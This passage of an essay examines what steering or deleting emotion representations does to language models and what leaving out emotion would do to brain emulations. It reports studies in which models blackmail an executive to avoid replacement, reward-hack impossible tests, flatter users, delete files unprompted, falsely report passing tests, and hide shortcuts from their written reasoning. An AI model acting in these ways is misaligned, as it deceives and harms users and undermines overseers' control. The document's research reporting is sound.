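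The vectors also resemble each other in roughly the way human emotions do. Their main axis correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had not been through chatbot training, and got 0.72. So a model can acquire this structure just by learning to predict text. But Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 even in the model's representations of words before any layer had processed them. Some of the structure therefore comes from what the words mean, and the structure is weak evidence of what the vectors do.

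Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that Claude feels anything. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on how people act under an emotion and is driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. The vectors mostly represent the emotion most relevant to the next few words, which may be a story character's emotion, and they don't keep a lasting record of Claude's own state. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that human emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations change its output without doing this.

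*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) compares such a state to an actor's knowledge that his character is in pain. The actor keeps track of the pain, and it affects what he says, but he doesn't feel it. If the vectors affect behaviour but nobody feels them, a company that removed a copy's emotions out of kindness would make the copy less like the nurse without sparing it any suffering.

### Making a task more attractive

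Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the vectors influence what Claude prefers. They listed 64 activities and had Claude choose between every possible pair, in both orders. They then gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. On the usual scale,

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B) / 400))

where A and B are the two scores. This is the softmax rule again in different units, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

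The "blissful" vector tended to be more active when Claude read about activities it preferred (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector when it read about those it avoided (−0.74). To test whether the vectors affected Claude's choices, the researchers used steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector while the model runs. They steered Claude as it read half of the activities but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. An activity that had won half its contests against a rival would now win 77% of them with "blissful" added, or 15% with "hostile" added.

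They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more closely a vector had tracked Claude's preferences beforehand, the more it changed them when added (r = 0.85). In the simple model of choice, the vectors seem to contribute to an option's value.

The effect is large, but the added vector was also strong, at half the average strength of the model's activity in those layers. Even with the average gain of 212 points, the fraud would still rank almost 600 points below formatting tables. Adding the bliss vector to an option also can't show what Claude would prefer without any emotion vectors, just as adding a bad smell to a room can't show how people would judge without disgust.

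### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes one of the riskier experiments, which tests what the model does under pressure. Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, but the released version rarely does.

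Adding the "desperate" representation raised Claude's blackmail rate, and adding the "calm" representation lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Subtracting "nervous" also raised the blackmail rate, even though the other results so far would suit a builder who wanted to turn down painful emotions. Anthropic suggests that the model lost some hesitation that had been holding it back. Lorazepam, which relieves anxiety, similarly made volunteers slightly more accepting of hands-on harm. A builder who removed nervousness because it is unpleasant could also remove some of the copy's reluctance to do harm.

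A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail would have recorded the second result as an improvement.

We also can't predict the result from whether an emotion is pleasant. Williams points out that adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. The study steered with particular emotions, never along the general axis from unpleasant to pleasant, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone made the model's states more positive overall.

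In another experiment, Claude worked on programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Models sometimes respond to such tasks with reward hacking, which means passing the tests by a trick without doing the job. In one case, Claude had to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked as Claude considered cheating, and fell once a trick that worked only on the test lists passed the tests. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it, which showed that the "desperate" vector influenced Claude's behavior as well as reflecting it.

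Williams reports that adding the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell people what they want to hear. If the company turned this vector down in the nurse's copy, the copy might flatter families less but also be colder to frightened patients, because the same vector becomes active before Claude comforts someone who is sad.

### When calm does damage

Calm looks like the safest emotion to add in some tasks but not in others. Anthropic later tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, for destructive actions such as deleting files without being asked. Its researchers cut off real programming sessions just before the destructive action and had the model continue from that point many times.

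Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vector made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Adding frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors also tended to be more active before a destructive action than before a pause to think. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected, and suspects that negative emotion prompts the model to stop and think, as it can make people ruminate.

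These results may not conflict as much as they seem to. In the blackmail scenario and the impossible tasks, the model is under pressure to do something drastic, and calm relieves that pressure. Calm could do harm in the programming sessions because the danger there is carelessness, and it removes a reason to check. The two models also differ, so this explanation is a guess until someone runs both experiments on the same one. Either way, a company couldn't expect one calming setting to make the nurse's copy safer everywhere, since she would have wanted it calm during an emergency but a little uneasy before discarding a patient's records.

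### An emotion or a predicament

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that emotion causes these effects. Stories about desperate people are also stories about people running out of options, so a vector built from them may represent the situation rather than the emotion. Adding the "desperate" vector would then indirectly give the model the context of having few options left, and the model may be continuing the way such stories usually go.

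Peiris's best evidence is that non-emotional traits such as "perfectionist" and "analytical" made Mythos Preview more careful, just as paranoia did. Plausibly, all of them put the model into the kind of situation that calls for caution. Another of Peiris's examples is less convincing. The model's "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose while it presented an incorrect proof, which Peiris considers odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

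An experiment on open models helps separate the two explanations. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly, and told them not to use emotional words. They derived a vector for "task badness" from the difference between the two sets of stories. They then gave Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B a programming task whose tests contradicted each other. Without steering, the model cheated in 97% of runs.

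| What the researchers subtracted (same strength) | Runs in which Qwen cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Only the part of task badness that overlaps with 53 emotion vectors | 33% |
| Only the rest of task badness | 70% |

A random vector did not change the cheating rate. The emotional part of task badness reduced cheating much more than the rest did, which is evidence against the view that emotion is only a stand-in for the situation. This evidence isn't decisive, because the emotion vectors may also carry information about predicaments. The dispute affects what people building a copy of a person think they are removing. If Peiris is right, removing "desperate" could also remove some of the copy's grasp of how few options a patient has left.

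### Too calm to notice failure

Larger subtractions in the same experiment came close to doing that. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted increasing amounts of task badness, measured as a fraction of the usual strength of Qwen's activity. In the runs without cheating, they also counted how often Qwen pointed out, after a rejection, that the tests contradicted each other.

| Amount subtracted | Runs that cheated | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
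|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the lowest of these doses, Qwen understood the problem and kept trying honest solutions for longer. At the highest dose, it never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after reading that the test had failed. If it thought it had succeeded, it had no reason to cheat in those runs.

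An ordinary competence test would have missed this. When the researchers gave the heavily steered model a solvable version of the task, it succeeded in all 20 runs, because in that version it was correct to believe the test had passed. Its score on a standard set of maths problems fell by only 5.8 percentage points. If the nurse's copy had the same fault, it might calmly record that a patient had taken pills he had spat out.

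The results varied in two other open models. Subtracting task badness reduced cheating in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't increase cheating. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, subtraction reduced cheating from 42% to 20% on one test and had no effect on another, where the instructions didn't make clear whether the shortcut was forbidden. Steering exaggerates how much these states matter in normal use, because the natural rise in task badness before Qwen cheated was only about a tenth of the moderate steering dose.

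### Turning down, calming and deleting

None of the experiments on Claude removed its emotions. They added or subtracted a fixed amount, which is different from deleting a direction altogether:

after subtraction: new activity = old activity − s × vector

after deletion: new activity = old activity − (amount along the vector) × vector

Here the vector has length 1 and s is the dose. Suppose the copy's activity along "nervous" is 1 during a routine request and 5 when it is about to do something risky. Steering by subtracting 3 changes these to −2 and 2. This is more like a drug, because the copy is less nervous throughout but a risky step still stands out by 4. Deletion is more like a lesion, because it makes both values 0 and the copy no longer gets any warning from this vector.

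Researchers have deleted emotion directions only on a small scale, and mostly to see what happens to emotional language or perception. *Centered Ablation* (2026) deleted the directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear one at a time while models wrote stories, and measured how much this disturbed the other three. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to removing emotion as a whole. In models that take images as well as text, it deleted everything that distinguished six emotion vectors from one another. This made the models much worse at recognising emotions than a random deletion of the same size did. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) switched off internal features linked to an emotion and counted how often a model stopped identifying that emotion correctly.

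| Change | Tested on | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Turn one emotion down | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen | blackmail, cheating |
| Add calm | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview | blackmail, cheating, destructive actions |
| Delete one emotion | open text models | story-writing, recognising emotions |
| Delete six emotions together | vision-language models | recognising emotions |
| Delete all the known emotion directions | apparently no model | moral verdicts and choices remain untested |

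The losses in recognition suggest that if a company deleted "afraid" from the nurse's copy so that it would never be frightened, the copy could also become worse at noticing fear in a patient. Williams reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant set of vectors reserved for Claude's own character. The model used the same ones for itself, for users and for people in stories. In principle, builders could look for a way to lower the "afraid" vector only when the copy was representing itself, but that would be more delicate than deleting the vector.

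Even turning a vector up or down can have effects that are hard to predict. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, by Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that effects on models' behaviour don't always grow steadily with the strength of an emotion. Similarly, turning up Claude's anger vector first increased blackmail and then led to other behaviour instead. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering changed behaviour even in models with as few as 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training.

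### Teaching a model not to show it

Stopping a model from expressing emotion is much easier than finding and removing whatever lies behind the expression. The simplest way is to tell it to stop. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested instructions to avoid a concept. The models almost entirely stopped mentioning it, but the concept remained active inside them, and their answers stayed closer to it in meaning than answers to prompts that had never mentioned it. This may be partly because the instruction named the concept. Still, if the nurse's copy stopped sounding worried when told to, that wouldn't show that the worry had gone.

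Claude can also express something different from its internal state without being asked to. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the representation of "calm", Claude cheated more often and its writing was obviously agitated, with capital letters and remarks to itself about cheating. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but Claude's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation in its tone.

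Training can work better than instructions. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied an earlier Gemma model that became distressed when users kept rejecting its answers, and wrote things like "I give up. Seriously." Reassuring the model helped, but about a tenth of its replies still showed strong frustration. They then trained it on 280 pairs of replies, teaching it to prefer a calm reply to a frustrated one on the same number puzzle. Across their tests, highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. After training, the model did no worse at maths, reasoning or tests of emotional understanding.

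Soligo and colleagues measured emotion inside the model and found that it had fallen too, so the training apparently did more than teach Gemma not to express it. This is good evidence that builders can reduce a distress-like state without an obvious loss of ability. But a model that can still do maths may not make the same moral choices as before, and Qwen's solved tasks show that tests of ability can miss problems. Soligo and colleagues also warn that in more capable models, removing the expression of emotion might leave its cause in place.

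Anthropic also worries that a model trained to suppress emotional expression could learn to mask its internal states, and could then conceal other things too. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a comparable effect. A training run accidentally penalised shortcuts that a model discussed in its written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

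Suppose the company trains the nurse's copy to stop writing "I'm worried about him", because families find it upsetting. If the training reduces the worry itself, the copy may stop ringing the man's brother. If it only hides the worry, the copy may still ring, but the daughter will have lost a useful warning and the copy will have had some practice at hiding things from her. The company could check by comparing activity on the "nervous" and "afraid" vectors before and after the training, and by counting the calls to the brother. It would need both measures, because training might change how the model represents worry, and activity on the old vectors could then fall to zero while the copy was still just as worried.

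## Brain emulations that leave out or turn down emotion

Claude learned about emotion from text, whereas a brain emulation would get its emotions more directly, by reproducing the processes that generate them in a particular brain. No emulation of a human brain exists, so the evidence on removing emotion from one comes from partial models, theories and the cases already described.

Builders could make an unemotional copy of the nurse by accident if they leave out parts of her brain that are hard to measure. They could also copy her emotions and then deliberately turn them down so that the copy suffers less or works better. Accidental loss is the more immediate worry, because current brain models already omit most of the chemistry involved in emotion.

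### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation matches it by reproducing the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

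The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* both estimate that emulating a human brain is a few decades away. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped in enough detail to see individual synapses, the connections between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Better AI could help trace neurons faster, but laboratories would still have to preserve, slice and photograph an entire brain.

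The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Such a model would be a simulation rather than an emulation unless it also reproduced the causal processes inside the brain.

### What current models leave out

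The online summary, Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists what a model needs to count as a "minimal brain emulation":

- nearly all of the brain's neurons
- an accurate map of the synapses
- different types of cell
- neurons at least as detailed as "point neurons", which add up their inputs without modelling the cell's shape
- a timescale fast enough to capture neurons firing

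The list doesn't include neuromodulators, a body, or plasticity (the ability of connections to change with experience). Zanichelli and colleagues stress that meeting the minimum doesn't make an emulation accurate, and they don't consider whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

A model could meet even the first requirement and still lack important parts of the brain. The full report sets the threshold for a whole brain at 90% of its neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and fewer than 1 billion lie outside the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. A model could therefore lack the hypothalamus and brainstem, which help control hunger, fear and arousal, and still contain almost 99% of the neurons. The online summary raises the threshold to 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, but a model could still meet it without the hypothalamus, which is about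 the size of an almond.

Fruit fly models show how much behaviour can survive such omissions. Shiu and colleagues built one in 2024 from a map of more than 127,000 neurons. It got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mainly about feeding and grooming, even though it treated neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as if they simply excited their neighbours. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a later demonstration by the company Eon Systems, which connected 139,255 simulated neurons to a simulated body. The fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it has no plasticity and can't form a memory, which someone who only watched it groom wouldn't notice.

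Lu and colleagues have run a human-scale brain model with 86 billion neurons. They estimated its wiring from brain scans and included receptors only for glutamate and GABA, the brain's main fast signalling chemicals. After training, its predictions of people's emotional ratings of pictures correlated at 0.66 with the real ratings. A model without dopamine or serotonin can therefore predict emotional reactions fairly well, so a good prediction is little evidence that the builders have copied the emotion.

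Brains also use many neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that can act for long periods. One of them, oxytocin, influences how mothers bond with newborn babies. Electron microscopes, the main tool for mapping synapses, reveal little about which receptors a synapse has. A scan of the nurse's brain might therefore preserve her memory of her daughter's birth but not record how strongly oxytocin affected her.

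### Byrnes's theory of learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a theory that explains why such omissions could leave an emulation without human motives. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, describes it in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do little at birth and learns from experience to understand the world and make plans. Evolution has largely fixed how the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works. It supplies the drives, reflexes and rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns to pursue.

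The steering subsystem can't understand a concept like "colleague" or "dignity", yet people feel shame and pride about such things. Byrnes proposes a link between the two systems, which might work like this in the nurse:

1. When she is a baby, her steering subsystem makes her uneasy whenever she hears crying.
2. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict this unease from whatever she is perceiving or thinking. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the rest weaken.
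3. The predictions come to depend on more abstract ideas. By adulthood, the thought "he'll be alone tonight" is enough.
4. Her steering subsystem responds to the prediction with real unease, and she goes to see the patient.
5. Her relief afterwards makes her likelier to visit the next one.

If builders copied only the learning subsystem, the emulation would still have the nurse's idea of a lonely patient, and perhaps the trained prediction, but nothing would respond to either. Building a learning subsystem from scratch would be riskier, because it could learn to pursue almost anything, depending on the rewards the builders chose. People with early-onset damage, who seem not to have learned some ordinary moral lessons, may be a partial parallel.

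Marblestone finds the theory promising but "far from validated in its details". A 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had stored many specific instincts there. Other researchers have found circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to copy, so a reward can depend on a standard the animal has learned.

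None of these studies tests whether human values need the steering subsystem. Having that subsystem may not be enough either, because the patients with vmPFC damage lost most of their compassion and guilt even though their hypothalamus and brainstem were presumably intact. If Byrnes is right, builders would have to copy the connections between the two systems as carefully as the systems themselves.

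### Filling the gaps with machine learning

The usual reason to trust an emulation's values is that it copies whatever produced them in the original brain. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* argues that emulating an entire human brain seems more likely than other kinds of AI to reproduce human motives, but that it is unclear whether those motives would last in such an alien environment.

This reason weakens if builders use machine learning to replace parts they can't measure. Suppose they don't know how serotonin affects one of the nurse's circuits. They could put a small neural network in its place and train it until the emulation's answers matched her recorded ones. They would then lose the extra assurance that comes from copying the cause. As with a good simulation, they would know only that the emulation matched her on the questions they had checked.

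A study of courting flies gives some idea of how much of a brain's internal activity a model can recover from behaviour alone. Cowley and colleagues switched off 23 types of visual neuron, one type at a time, and trained a model to behave as the altered flies did. The model's internal activity had a correlation of about 0.35 with recordings from real neurons, which it had not seen in training. Learning to match behaviour had evidently made the model's internal activity more like the fly's, but not by much. The builders of the nurse's model would have less evidence to work with, since they couldn't switch off parts of her brain one at a time.

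How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. A network that replaces one well-understood type of neuron is less worrying than one that replaces the hypothalamus. It also depends on how long the training examples last, because a replacement that matches the nurse for 30 seconds could still learn differently than she would over a month.

### Altering moods and motives on purpose

Builders with a complete emulation could control its moods far more precisely than a doctor can control a patient's. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an emulated worker's "hedonic tone", or how good or bad the worker generally feels, would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery, so we couldn't infer how emulations felt from how hard they worked.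 Bostrom also discusses giving AI the right values by changing an emulation's motives, a method he calls "emulation modulation".

Builders have good reasons to want such control. An emulation that reproduces the nurse's pain circuits is more likely to really suffer than a language model that has read about pain. It might wake up to find that it has no body and that a thousand other copies share its memories. It could understandably panic, and a panicking or angry copy with access to patients' records could do a lot of harm. Builders could turn its distress down for the first few hours and restore it later, which would be much safer than deleting it.

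A company might also remove emotion for a less admirable reason, to reduce what it owes its digital workers. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider the possibility that digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. If those claims depended on being able to suffer and enjoy things, removing that ability would weaken them. Chalmers would object that the company still owed a good deal to a conscious Vulcan.

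The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of artificial minds. *Superintelligence 22*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his comparison with choosing a country to live in. He argues that most of us would look for capable, law-abiding neighbours and wouldn't care much how they answered a survey about values. This is sensible advice for hiring an emulation as a bookkeeper. But the nurse's daughter wants to know what her mother would have advised, and a law-abiding emulation could still give different advice.

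Hanson also expects emulations to change even if no one adjusts their emotions. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he predicts they would base their identity less on their personality and more on belonging to a team. A copy of the nurse that thought this way might approve of decisions she would have rejected.

The reading group's notes also question whether digital drugs could be precise enough to set values. A drug that replaces someone's mistaken idea of happiness with a better one is hard to imagine, and anyone who could design it would probably already know how to specify values. A commenter in the same discussion worries that minds would be fragile as software, because evolution made brains robust to ageing and injury but not to changes that only a programmer could make. The commenter suggests that a pill or two could have turned Gandhi against pacifism.

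The modest effects in the drug trials suggest that this exaggerates what ordinary pills can do. But the programmer of an emulation could switch off every serotonin receptor in it, which no doctor can do in a patient.

### How a value could fade

A small calculation shows how an alteration could pass a test on the first day and fail later. Suppose the nurse's emulation has learned that sitting with a frightened patient is worth 1. After each visit, it updates this value with the rule for learning from prediction errors:

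V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the learned value, r is how rewarding the visit felt, and α is the learning rate, set here at 0.05. If visits still feel as good as they used to (r = 1), V doesn't change. If the builders have removed the feeling (r = 0), each visit reduces V by 5%. V falls from 1 to 0.95 after one visit, 0.60 after ten, and about 0.08 after 50.

The outcome depends on what the builders change. Suppose the emulation can either make the visit or tidy a cupboard, which it values at 0.4, and chooses between them by the earlier softmax rule with T = 0.2. On the first day, it chooses the visit 95% of the time whatever the alteration. The table shows what happens after it has done each task 50 times.

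| Alteration | Value of visiting | Value of tidying | Chooses the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.40 | 95% |
| Halve every reward | 0.54 | 0.22 | 83% |
| Remove every reward | 0.08 | 0.03 | 56% |
| Add 0.5 to every reward | 1.46 | 0.86 | 95% |
| Remove every reward and freeze learning | 1.00 | 0.40 | 95% |

Without any reward, the emulation ends up choosing almost at random, and neither task is worth much to it.

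Adding the same amount to every reward, like a drug that lifts mood, does not change how the emulation ranks tasks. It could still make the emulation too willing to act, because a task that used to feel slightly bad (−0.3) would now feel good (+0.2), and the emulation might do it rather than do nothing.

If learning is frozen, an emulation keeps its old values permanently, which is roughly the case with Eon's fly. Such an emulation would keep visiting a patient even if the patient came to dread the visits.

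### Why adult values might last

The calculation assumes that a value lasts only as long as the feeling behind it, which is probably too pessimistic about adults. The apathetic patient KD seems to have kept values that he had stopped acting on, and people whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood still reject harming others for selfish reasons.

Values can also have more than one source of support. The nurse visits frightened patients partly because she thinks she should and partly out of habit. If her judgment that the visit was worthwhile supplied half the reward, removing the feeling would leave r at 0.5, and the value would settle there instead of falling to zero. But the case of the apathetic professor shows that this support is limited, because his sense of duty kept up only his old routines.

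People adapt to paralysis and to the removal of glands, and patients with little bodily feedback do well on the Iowa Gambling Task. A mind can therefore cope with large changes in the signals from its body, which makes an emulation's lack of a body less worrying. But these people still had the brain regions that produce affect, which may have helped them adapt, so their cases don't show that an emulation could do without a hypothalamus.

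### Testing an altered copy against an unaltered one

Builders of a brain emulation could alter one copy of a mind and compare it with unaltered copies, an experiment that is impossible with patients.

1. Before the scan, the nurse answers several hundred questions twice, a few weeks apart, and makes some choices with real consequences. Current methods of mapping synapses require slicing up the brain, so there would be no second chance to ask her.
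2. The builders start three copies, two unaltered and one with its emotions turned down. The two unaltered copies show how often identical copies disagree by chance.
3. Each copy answers the nurse's questions several times, with the names and wording changed. Some questions come in opposite forms, such as whether the father should move and whether he should stay at home.
4. Each copy makes real choices, such as whether to give up pay or effort to help a stranger. It also gets chances to help that nobody points out.
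5. The copies work for several months. They then repeat the tests, with some new kinds of case added.
6. The builders restore the altered copy's emotions and ask which of its decisions it still accepts. The unaltered copies judge the same decisions without knowing who made them.

The test would need many different questions, not just repeats of the same few. Suppose the unaltered copies disagree with each other on 10% of the questions, and the altered copy disagrees with an unaltered one on 20%. The testers would need about 200 separate questions per comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

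The delay helps to separate the possible causes of a change.

| First day | After several months | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copy differs from the others | It still differs | Emotion was directly shaping its judgments |
| All three agree with the nurse | Only the altered copy has changed | Emotion was maintaining its values or helping it learn |
| All three agree with the nurse | All three have changed in the same way | Life as an emulation, or a fault they share |
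| All three agree with the nurse | All three still agree with her | No effect yet on anything the test covers |

The nurse's own answers are essential because all three copies could have the same fault. If the scan had missed her response to oxytocin, the unaltered copies would agree with each other but still differ from her.

A copy that visited more patients would also learn different things from one that stayed away, so some later differences between the copies could come from experience rather than from the alteration. The builders could reduce this problem by giving all three the same scripted cases for part of the time.

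Simulating the delay could take years. Lu's human-scale model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, so a month of the copies' lives would take between five and ten years. Faster hardware could solve this, but the test also raises a moral problem, because the two unaltered copies would keep their full capacity for panic and pain throughout, which the alteration was supposed to prevent.

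Both problems would tempt the builders to shorten the delay. But in the illustration, an emulation without reward that did each task once a day would still choose the visit 89% of the time after a week, down from 95% at the start. The testers would need about 300 choices from each copy to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference.
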